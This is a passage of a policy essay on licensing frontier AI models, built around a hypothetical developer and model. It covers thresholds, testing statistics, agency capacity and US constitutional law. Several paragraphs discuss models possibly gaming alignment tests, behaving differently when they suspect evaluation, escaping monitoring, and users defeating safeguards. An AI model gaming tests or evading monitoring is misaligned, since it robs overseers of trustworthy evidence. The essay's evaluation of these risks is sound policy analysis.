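Let V be $2 billion, L $1 billion, c $50 million and q 10%. If no license were required, Northfield would release Heron whatever the test found, so the test would waste $50 million. If a license were required, testing would have an expected gain of $1.75 billion. The harm to the public might be $100 billion, but this doesn't affect Northfield's choice in either case, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Real developers also test their models to protect their reputations or because they care about safety, so the difference is usually smaller.

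The AI Now Institute suggests that requiring approval for AI systems could make them better understood, as happened with drugs. Its report cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to study them.

However, the veto gives companies a reason to produce evidence that satisfies the regulator, whether or not it is true. The incentive therefore works only if the agency can tell good evidence from bad. Northfield has $2 billion at stake and may be tempted to hide a bad result, or to study only the dangers on the agency's list. AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* warns of "check-box certification" and regulatory capture.

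If it can, licensing has two advantages over the other instruments. It acts before the harm, which matters a great deal when nobody could reverse the harm or pay for it afterwards. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer. If nobody knows whether Heron is dangerous, Northfield has to wait until it can show that Heron is safe enough, whereas without licensing it could release Heron anyway. This is reasonable when a mistaken approval could do far more harm than a mistaken delay, and when the developer has most of the information. It is a poor rule for modest risks, because no developer can remove all doubt and many useful products would be delayed. The case for licensing therefore depends on applying it only to risks that pass the high threshold Anderljung and colleagues propose.

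### How far does the drug analogy go?

Tutt compares drugs with complex algorithms because both can be dangerous in ways that buyers can't judge. Injuries can also be hard to trace to their cause, which weakens the pressure from lawsuits and bad publicity. These points and the argument about evidence also apply to frontier models.

The comparison is weaker for what the regulator approves. The FDA judges a drug for an intended use, at a known dose. Tutt was mainly writing about algorithms with a single job, for which an agency can set a numerical standard. One example was that a self-driving car should have fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, with 95% confidence. Even to show this, the manufacturer would need at least 265 million miles without a fatal accident, because a car with exactly that accident rate has about a 5% chance of driving that far without one. Heron's safety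 has no obvious unit of measurement like the mile, and the agency would be approving it for thousands of uses at once.

People also misuse AI models deliberately. Patients in a drug trial don't try to turn the pills into a weapon, but some of Heron's users may work hard to get around its safeguards and share their methods with others. A trial with ordinary users would reveal very little about this. A published model would also be impossible to recall. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered the remaining 234 gallons of the poisonous medicine, but inspectors couldn't recover a published model this way because people can keep copying it.

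Aviation is a closer match in some respects, which is why Salvador prefers it. Aircraft manufacturers build an expensive prototype, test it and keep monitoring the design in service, much as AI developers do. Salvador also cites the safety record of American commercial aviation, which had only two deaths from 2010 to 2024. That figure excludes the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an FAA-certified plane, which killed 346 people in Indonesia and Ethiopia. According to Salvador, Boeing had obtained an exemption from one requirement and covered up what it knew about unsafe systems. A regulator with decades of experience and precise rules can still approve something dangerous when the manufacturer conceals information.

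Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a medical treatment, because the model might speed up work across the whole economy. This is a serious objection to licensing general-purpose models, but people can still use the models already on the market while the agency reviews Heron, so they lose only the improvement Heron would have brought during the review. That loss would be small if Heron were a slightly better chatbot, but it could be very large if Heron could find and fix security flaws that attackers were about to exploit.

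## Can a regulator tell which models to refuse?

An agency reviewing a model like Heron has to decide which models need a license and what evidence would justify refusing one. The first question has workable answers, though they go out of date quickly. The second is harder because nobody yet has a reliable way to show that a general-purpose model is safe.

### How quickly does a compute threshold go out of date?

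California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses the same threshold as Salvador, 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25.

The higher threshold already misses important models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a forum post by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic later clarified that this is true even when training after the initial run is counted.

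"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, thinks the company's largest models probably used more. But an agency with a 10^26 threshold would still have had no authority over some models that were at the frontier when they came out. Kaplan adds that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, so an agency would need figures from developers to find out who had crossed the threshold.

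Better training methods are the main reason the line slips. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They used results from 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI) to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then modeled the relationship with compute as

C = k log F + b

where C is capability, F is the number of training operations, k is how strongly capability responds to compute, and b is the quality of the training methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Their central estimates were 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, and exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

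So a model that takes 10^26 operations now would take a sixth as many in a year and a thirty-sixth as many in two:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (lowest estimate) | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 6× (central estimate) | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 50× (highest estimate) | 10^26 | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

The range is very wide because Ho and colleagues could estimate k from only three families of models, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA. They also had to assume that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs. The figure of 6 is too uncertain to base a law on, but the direction is fairly certain, since Kaplan also says most of the 2026 Claude models needed so little compute because algorithms had improved rapidly.

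At the central rate, a threshold would have to halve about every four and a half months to keep covering models of the same ability. Lowering it that fast would make compute a much less convenient trigger. Suppose an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in training. A run of 10^26 operations that lasts 100 days then needs about 29,000 chips, and few data centers have that many. A run of 2.8 × 10^24 operations over the same period needs about 800. Far more organizations could afford that many, and inspectors would find it much harder to identify a developer who hadn't applied.

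Whether the threshold should fall depends on what the license is for. If the danger is a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, the threshold has to fall as that ability becomes cheaper to develop. If the danger comes from a model being well ahead of what everyone else has prepared for, the agency should follow the frontier, and the threshold might need to rise as developers spend more on training. In either case, a fixed threshold written into law would not stay suitable for long.

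Developers can also take a shortcut by training a small model on the output of a large one, a method called distillation. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the compute used in the final training run is a poor guide to where such a model's abilities came from. A threshold that counts only the final run would likewise miss the large model's contribution.

### Would another measure work better?

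In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first and usually largest stage of training, so lower is better. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Loss tracks ability more closely than a count of operations does, because it improves when training methods do. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks such as coding and is rewarded for success. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's post that show how much this matters. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities.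 OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but a lower score, 137 compared with 149. Comparisons between companies' models are rough, because each company measures loss on different data and Anthropic's tests used varying settings.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which could bring its own safety risks. This would be a familiar kind of vertical misalignment, in which developers stay within the limit but the danger moves elsewhere. Anthropic's alternative combines tests of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can escape monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building the next system.

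A capability threshold targets the danger directly, but one based on a single score for overall ability can still miss a dangerous model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted and worse on one that involved images. A model could therefore be unremarkable overall but exceptional at the one thing the agency is worried about. Thresholds for specific dangers avoid this problem, but it is hard to get people to agree on when a model has crossed one.

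Anthropic has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The company will count it as crossed when it sees, or expects to see, capabilities improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is a plausible cause. In a filing for its planned sale of shares, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded from the published evidence that Anthropic had apparently crossed it already (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra was giving a personal view and had not worked on METR's investigation.

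The definition is fairly precise by the standards of the field, yet informed people still disagreed, partly because it depends on what AI caused. Someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. In a legal dispute over a license, a developer could argue about that baseline for months.

Thresholds also change as people learn more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company can revise its policy quickly, whereas an agency might need a formal rulemaking. If an agency could revise thresholds just as quickly, developers would have good reason to be nervous.

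It is probably most practical to use both kinds of threshold in sequence. A fairly low compute threshold would determine only which developers have to run a short set of tests, and a worrying result would trigger a full review of the model. This arrangement would still miss small specialized models, such as some biological tools.

### When should an update need a new license?

The three Sonnet models illustrate why updates are hard to regulate. An agency that licensed the first and treated the others as routine revisions would have let through a 10-point rise. A full review of each model would have caught the rise, but requiring one for every update would also delay security fixes.

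Salvador proposes retesting models after significant changes, but someone would have to define "significant". Extra compute is the easiest trigger to check, and SB 53 already counts later training toward a model's total. But a compute trigger would miss changes that use little compute and have large effects, such as removing a safeguard, connecting the model to the internet or giving it tools to run laboratory equipment. A regulator could list such changes and require a review after any of them, regardless of how much compute they use.

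A rise in test scores is a better trigger for reviewing improvements in the model itself, provided the agency compares each update with the last version it reviewed. Otherwise, a developer could get from a harmless model to a dangerous one in small steps, none of which would require a review. Suppose a license allowed a rise of up to 8 points, and Sonnet 3.5 was the last version to get a full review. Sonnet 3.6 scored 3 points higher than 3.5, and 3.7 scored 7 points higher than 3.6, so neither would need a review if compared only with the version before it. But 3.7 scored 10 points higher than 3.5, so it would need a review if the agency compared those two.

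Urgent fixes need an exception, so the agency could let a developer release a patch at once and report it afterwards, as long as the patch only restricts what the model will do. It would still be sensible to repeat a few tests later, because retraining a model to refuse one kind of request can change how it handles others. The agency has to consider updates to an open-weight model before it grants the license, because people outside the company will make them. It should judge the model as it would be after someone has spent a modest sum trying to remove the safeguards.

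### Why are general-purpose models hard to test?

A language model has many uses, unlike a self-driving car, so no single test can settle whether it is safe. A model that drafts contracts without trouble may still be dangerous when someone asks it to search a company's software for flaws. Guha and colleagues say the technical challenge of licensing is to write standards that don't depend on the application. They consider a rule technically feasible only if experts agree on the engineering methods it requires, and experts often disagree about the methods for AI safety.

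Many abilities are also both useful and dangerous. A model that finds flaws in software helps both defenders and attackers, so a high score could be a reason to release the model or to hold it back. To justify refusing a model, the agency needs to identify a particular harm rather than point to the model's general capability. It also needs evidence that the model would make that harm more likely and that the developer's safeguards would fail to prevent it.

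Showing that a model can do something is much easier than showing that it can't. Testers can prove that a model is able to produce a working attack by getting it to produce one. If they fail, the model may lack the ability, or they may have asked in the wrong way.

A model's safeguards can withstand every attack in testing and still fail many times in use. Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts to get around the safeguards and all of them fail. The testers can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1 in 1,000, because at that rate they would have had only a 5% chance of seeing no successes. If users then make a million attempts, up to about 1,000 could still succeed. This assumes that testers try the same sorts of tricks as attackers, who have more time and learn from each other.

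Testing whether a model would act against its developer's wishes is even less developed. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for it, and outsiders find it hard to tell whether a model that does well on a company's alignment tests has merely learned in training to do well on them.

### What METR made of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's August report is close to what a licensing board would receive from a developer. Part of it covers misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment across many situations was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its precautions would probably prevent milder misalignment from causing a catastrophe. It concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low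 as of July 2026.

Three METR researchers reviewed this part in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic had reached the right conclusion. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

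This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could veto publication, but it redacted nothing, and they did not change their conclusions.

How a licensing board should act on a review like this depends on the legal test. If the test is whether the risk is low, the board should approve the models, since the reviewers agreed that it was. If the developer must show that the risk is low, there is a strong case for refusal. Supporters of licensing usually want the second test because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Applied strictly in 2026, that test could have blocked models that the reviewers thought were probably fine.

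The reviewers' reasoning also goes out of date quickly, because an argument that rests on a model's limited abilities gets weaker with each more capable model. A board therefore could not apply its approval of one model to the next.

In a March review of a different report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A board that decides before release would not have this evidence, although a limited trial release could supply some of it. METR also warned that models may act differently when they suspect they are being tested, which makes the results harder to interpret.

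### How many refusals would be mistakes?

If dangerous models are rare, most of a regulator's refusals can be mistaken even when its test is fairly accurate. Suppose an agency reviews 20 models, one of which is dangerous, and refuses every model its test flags. If the test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, the agency would refuse an average of 0.8 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones, so about 70% of its refusals would be mistaken.

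On average, the regulator will refuse 0.8 dangerous models (80% of 1) and 1.9 safe ones (10% of 19), so about 70% of its refusals (1.9 of 2.7) will be of safe models. It also has a one in five chance of licensing the dangerous model.

Now give the agency a second test that is just as accurate and whose errors have nothing to do with those of the first. It can refuse a model only when both tests flag it, or when either does:

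| Rule for refusal | Safe models refused, on average | Share of refusals that fall on safe models | Chance of missing the dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test flags it | 1.9 | 70% | 20% |
| Both tests flag it | 0.19 | 23% | 36% |
| Either test flags it | 3.61 | 79% | 4% |

If the agency refuses a model only when both tests flag it, most safe models get through, but a disastrous approval becomes considerably more likely. Refusing a model when either test flags it reduces that risk but blocks more safe models. Adding tests of the same quality doesn't remove this tradeoff, though the agency could use a second flag to decide between refusing a model and allowing a narrower release.

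The improvement also depends on the two tests having different errors, and tests for the same danger may well share weaknesses. Suppose the second test flags half of the safe models that the first wrongly flagged, and 90% of the dangerous models that the first correctly flagged. If the agency refuses only models that both tests flag, 57% of its refusals would be of safe models. A laboratory trial and an attempt to break the safeguards would probably make a better pair than two sets of written questions.

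The share of mistaken refusals also depends on which models the rules cover. If a good threshold had excluded more of the harmless models beforehand, so that 4 of the 20 were dangerous, a regulator using a single test would on average wrongly refuse 1.6 models and rightly refuse 3.2. The share of mistaken refusals would fall from 70% to 33% with the same test.

### Refusing without certainty

Supporters of licensing can rightly reply that tests for some dangers are getting better. The controlled biology trials of 2026 were far more informative than the MIT exercise of 2023. Reviewers have also gained access to more evidence. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The result is more useful to a regulator than a simple pass, because METR agreed that the catastrophic risk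 from the company's mid-July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

But models are improving too, and the tests may not be keeping up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Benchmarks in general stop being useful within months or a few years. Once most models score close to 100%, a test can no longer separate a strong model from a much stronger one, and it takes time to write harder questions.

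A better reply is that a regulator can refuse a model that is probably safe if wrongly approving it would do enough harm. Let H be the harm from approving a dangerous model and D the harm from refusing a safe one. In the example with one test, a flagged model has about a 30% chance of being dangerous, so refusing it makes sense if 0.3 × H is greater than 0.7 × D, or if H is more than about 2.4 times D. A model that could help cause a pandemic easily meets this condition, so it may be worth refusing such models when they are flagged, even if about 70% of those refusals are mistaken.

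By the same arithmetic, the test doesn't affect the regulator's decision when the harm is extremely large. A model that passes still has about a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, so if H is more than about 86 times D, the agency should refuse that model too. This explains some of the disagreement over licensing. People who expect a wrong approval to cause a catastrophe can accept every number in the example and still think a license based on this test is worthless, because they would want to hold back all 20 models until someone invents a better test.

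But H should include only the harm that a refusal would prevent, so it may be smaller than D if attackers can already download an equally helpful model.

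## Could a government run a licensing scheme, and would courts allow it?

Even with good tests and a sensible rule for when to refuse a license, the agency still needs experts to run the tests, some leverage over developers in other countries, and legal powers that courts will uphold. The United States is a useful test case because it already licenses one kind of AI and its Supreme Court has recently narrowed what federal agencies can do.

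### AI that the FDA already licenses

The FDA authorizes medical devices that use AI, such as software that looks for signs of disease in a scan. It authorized the first in 1995. The total was 950 by August 2024, according to Guha and colleagues, and 1,614 by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Annual authorizations rose from 64 in 2018 to 253 in 2024, so an agency can learn to handle a growing number of AI products.

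Most of these reviews were much lighter than the one Heron would need. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 96% of the devices listed by mid-2025 had come through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This makes sense for a program that reads chest X-rays when several similar ones are already sold, but it would be a poor way to review a frontier model, because regulators are worried about what the model can do that earlier ones couldn't.

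As of September 2026, the FDA had also not authorized any device that uses generative AI or a large language model, the technology behind frontier models. In a 2026 discussion paper, it was still asking the public how to evaluate such devices before and after they go on sale.

The FDA's method for handling updates would transfer better. Under *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can include planned changes in its original application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each one. Northfield could get advance approval for retraining Heron to refuse more requests, as long as it repeated certain tests each time. It couldn't sensibly get advance approval for making Heron more capable in general, because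 nobody could list beforehand what the improved model could do.

Speed is a bigger problem. The FDA's median review of a drug application took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications had fallen to 10.1 months, but researchers found that the agency may have saved time by relying on less evidence.

Even a 10.1-month review is very slow for AI. If Northfield applied in March 2026, it would get its answer in January 2027. METR was reviewing the risks of Claude Opus 4.6 that March, and by June Anthropic had two newer models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that training methods improve sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed to match Heron would fall by a factor of about 4.5 during the review, from 3 × 10^26 operations to about 6.6 × 10^25. That is below Salvador's threshold of 10^26, so a competitor could release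 a matching model without a license before the agency had decided about Heron.

An agency licensing frontier AI would therefore have to decide in weeks. It could do this by accepting less evidence, which would defeat much of the purpose of licensing, or by employing many more reviewers.

### Who would do the reviewing?

The US government's nearest equivalent to a reviewing staff is a small testing center in the Department of Commerce. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop reports that it received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years. Its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), received $1.85 billion, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members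 of Congress asked for full funding.

IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates the center's funding at about $15 million, counting part of a government loan, and says even a limited version would need an estimated $26 million a year. A House bill would provide $20 million, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million. The British government announced £100 million of initial funding in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute.

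None of the American figures includes the cost of running a licensing scheme. If the center reviewed 20 models a year, $10 million would give it $500,000 for each, a hundredth of what Northfield might spend on testing Heron. With $100 million, it could spend $5 million on each, which might be enough to check a developer's evidence and repeat some experiments, but the developer would still have to do most of the testing. Congress could also charge applicants fees, as it has done for drug companies since 1992.

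Money alone wouldn't solve the staffing problem. The center's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials out of the center. By November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the center's staff were reporting informally to a White House office.

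Political control would matter more if the center issued licenses. A president who dislikes the center's findings can already keep them from the public. A president who controlled licensing could also keep a company's product off the market, or approve a dangerous one as a favor.

### One agency or many?

Current proposals tend to give licensing to a single body. Guha and colleagues object that high-risk fields already have regulators that know them well. A single AI agency might find it hard to use that expertise without duplicating it, and the government already struggles to hire and keep technical staff. If Northfield sold Heron to hospitals for diagnosing cancer, the FDA would understand the consequences of a missed tumor much better than a new AI agency would.

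One can reply, drawing on Mark and Scher, that the FDA can regulate AI in medical devices and the FAA in aircraft, but no existing agency has authority over a frontier model before somebody puts it to a particular use. Neither agency could stop Northfield from publishing Heron. A person who uses a chatbot to plan a biological attack isn't using a medical device or an aircraft, so dividing the work among existing regulators would leave none of them responsible for this danger.

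The two positions are compatible if the new agency has a narrow job. It could license the training and release of a few frontier models, while existing regulators judged the products built with them. Northfield would need two approvals for a diagnostic version of Heron, but the agencies could share the test results. The case against a super-agency is much stronger if the agency would also license particular uses, such as facial recognition in the Hawley and Blumenthal framework.

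A licensing agency may find it difficult to keep its job narrow. Guha and colleagues point out that developers have published the designs of many sophisticated systems, that the software for training them is free, and that small models keep catching up with large ones. If the agency licensed every model above a fixed level of ability, its workload would grow each year.

### Foreign developers and published models

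An American licensing law would apply to Northfield and to foreign companies that sell access to their models in the United States, but it couldn't stop a foreign company from training a model in its own country. Guha and colleagues compare the problem with export controls on technologies such as facial recognition. Software proved so hard to track that governments focused on hardware, and hardware companies can alter their products to avoid the controls.

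A foreign developer that ignored the law would lose American customers if it charged for access, but it would have less to lose if it gave its model away. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models, amid concern about Chinese ones. *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that Nvidia organized an industry letter opposing limits, which OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence drew attention.

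Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could implement a ban on open-weight models. A ban could stop reputable American companies from using a foreign model, but someone planning a biological attack is unlikely to obey a rule against downloading a file. The ban would therefore mostly restrict people who pose no such threat.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls on such models can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. In June 2026 Anthropic could disable two models worldwide after an export-control order, because it had never published their weights. Once the weights are public, a government has to work through other people:

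| Point of control | What the government could require | Who could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that host models for customers | Checking customers, watching for misuse, removing a model | Anyone who has enough hardware |
| Chip makers and data centers | Limits on sales, permission for large training runs | Users of small models and people who already own chips |
| Companies that build products on the model | Approval for sensitive uses, such as medicine | People who use the model privately |
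| Suppliers of dangerous materials, such as synthetic DNA | Screening orders and customers | Hackers and others who need no materials |

Hosting companies are probably the most useful of these for large models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes most export controls, argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. A published model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fill 1,000 gigabytes, so running it would take at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most people would have to rent those chips, and the company renting them out could check who they were. But a determined group could buy 13 chips, and a model with 20 billion parameters would fit on one.

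A license for open-weight models is therefore most useful when a domestic developer is well ahead of foreign ones. Refusing to let Northfield publish Heron would delay the spread of Heron's abilities until a foreign developer caught up. The delay could help if, for example, software companies used the time to fix flaws that Heron had found.

### Why a licensing agency needs a statute

American agencies have only the powers Congress gives them. CAISI couldn't start issuing licenses on its own, because its parent, NIST, can write standards and arrange voluntary commitments but has no authority to enforce them.

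A president could try to base licensing on an existing law. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct supplies for national defense. Nobody challenged the order in court before it was revoked. Mark and Scher think the act might let the government demand information about large training runs but wouldn't let it block a model's release, because the act's purpose is to secure supplies.

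Recent Supreme Court rulings have made it riskier to stretch old laws. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court rejected a climate rule that would have pushed power companies away from coal. It held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a question of such economic and political importance, a principle known as the major questions doctrine. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing would raise a major question. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute.

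In a third ruling, *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 20, 2026), the Court held by six votes to three that a president's emergency power to regulate imports does not include the power to impose tariffs (Barbero and Dixon, 2026, *Lessons From Justices' Split On Major Questions Doctrine*). Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, calls the decision fractured and the future of the major questions doctrine far from settled. Still, the ruling seems to weaken any president's claim that a general power over trade or supplies includes a power to license AI.

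Congress would have to give the agency a clear power to refuse permission to train or release a model. It should be less specific about which models need a license, because a fixed compute threshold would soon be out of date. The safest statute would probably also describe the danger and explicitly let the agency revise the threshold.

### How quickly could the agency change its rules?

Even with a good statute, revising the threshold could take most of a year. An important new rule normally goes to the White House budget office for up to 90 days. The agency then publishes the proposal and takes public comments for 30 to 60 days, or as long as 180 for a complex rule. After the agency has answered the comments, the budget office can take another 90 days. With an ordinary comment period, these steps total 210 to 240 days, not counting the time the agency spends writing. At the central estimate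 of efficiency gains, a threshold that was right at the start would be about three times too high by the end.

The agency also needs approval before it can ask ten or more companies or people the same questions, as licensing forms might well do. Mark and Scher say approval can take up to 208 days, but their total leaves out the budget office's final review. With that review included, the steps they list add up to 268 days.

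They want Congress to exempt the agency from much of this procedure. Skipping public comment has plenty of precedent: a 2012 government survey found that agencies had issued about a third of their rules without advance notice. But public comment also lets outside researchers point out that a test is useless or a threshold is too low. A better compromise might be to hold a full comment period on the method for setting the threshold, then let the agency update the number quickly as new evidence comes in. The agency would still have to explain each change, because courts can strike down a rule that ignores important evidence.

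Taking a license away requires some procedure too. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia couldn't suspend an uninsured driver's license after an accident without holding a hearing on whether the driver might be at fault. Northfield could probably demand a hearing before the agency revoked its license for Heron. In an emergency, the agency might be able to act before a hearing, as cities can when they seize spoiled food. Mark and Scher also suggest that licenses should expire unless the developer renews them, so that no company gains an indefinite right to offer a model. This is a legal argument for the routine renewals that Salvador considered unnecessary.

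### Is refusing publication a restraint on speech?

A prior restraint is a government action that blocks speech before it happens, and American courts usually presume it is unconstitutional. Whether that presumption protects Northfield's plan to publish Heron depends partly on whether a file of model weights (trained parameters) counts as speech.

The closest precedent is a case about encryption. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required permission from the State Department, which refused to let him share the code or his paper about it. Bernstein sued, and a district court held that both were speech. On appeal, the court distinguished source code, which people can read, from object code, which only instructs a machine. The case never reached the Supreme Court and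 is not binding.

Mark and Scher think a model's weights resemble object code because they are billions of numbers that nobody reads or discusses one by one. They expect courts to protect the training algorithms, which engineers do read and discuss, and the text that people produce with the model.

Another article in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expression and so have a strong claim to be "pure speech". Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* counters that a model's outputs are not messages from one human to another. For example, ChatGPT might name Paul as the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagreed. The article accepts that some AI laws could still be unconstitutional.

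In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) prefers to treat AI outputs as speech because otherwise the government could decide what AI is allowed to tell people. This is a good reason to worry about vague licensing powers, which could let an agency deny a license over a model's political answers and call the decision a safety measure. The worry is smaller if the agency can deny a license only for a few specific dangers.

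Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, concludes that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. Mark and Scher give the same advice, and list four safeguards that courts have required when a license restricts speech:

1. The law must set clear standards for approval and refusal.
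2. The agency must decide promptly.
3. The applicant must be able to challenge a refusal in court.
4. The government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal.

The first safeguard conflicts with Schuett and colleagues' advice to start with broad principles and add specific rules later. A principle such as "the model must be safe" would leave officials too much discretion. A narrower one, such as "the model must not substantially help a novice make a biological weapon", would be easier to defend.

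A court would also ask whether the agency was judging the content of speech. If it was, the refusal to grant a license would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest, a standard that laws rarely meet. If the rule was neutral about content, a substantial connection to an important interest would be enough. A test for pathogen instructions examines what a model writes, so a court could easily apply the stricter standard.

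Mark and Scher think that a refusal could pass even then. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government ban people from teaching designated terrorist groups about law and peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups were planning an attack on the United States. Helping a novice make a pathogen is fairly similar. Mark and Scher are less confident that a refusal based on the danger of losing control of AI would pass, because some judges may find that danger too abstract. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, also sees only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

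Blocking Heron would be even harder to defend in court if an equally dangerous model were already available, because a judge might reasonably ask how the block would protect anyone. In 1979 a court stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about hydrogen bomb design, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

### Who has to prove what?

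The fourth safeguard could undermine one of licensing's main advantages, that the developer has to prove its model is safe. An agency that found a developer's evidence inadequate, as METR's reviewers found Anthropic's, could probably refuse a license only if the developer had the burden of proof.

Congress could reduce the conflict by requiring developers to submit certain tests. The agency could then reject an incomplete application by showing that a test was missing, without proving the model was dangerous. It would need stronger evidence to refuse a complete application. Mark and Scher say the four safeguards wouldn't be necessary if a court treated the license as a neutral rule about the time, place or manner of speech.

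A license to train Heron would probably face a weaker free-speech challenge than a license to publish it, because a training run doesn't communicate anything to the public. The agency could therefore require Northfield to prove more about its security before training than about its weights before publication. But the government might have to prove its case at the publication stage, where a mistaken approval can't be reversed.

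## What have governments that already hold back AI models shown?

The United States and China have both kept AI models from the public until officials were satisfied with them. The US government did this in June 2026 without a licensing law, forcing two models off the market and limiting the release of a third within two weeks. China has required government review of public chatbots since 2023. Both cases show how officials use the power to make a developer wait, though neither system is much like the agency that would review Heron.

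### Executive Order 14409

The American case began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of cyber abilities to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

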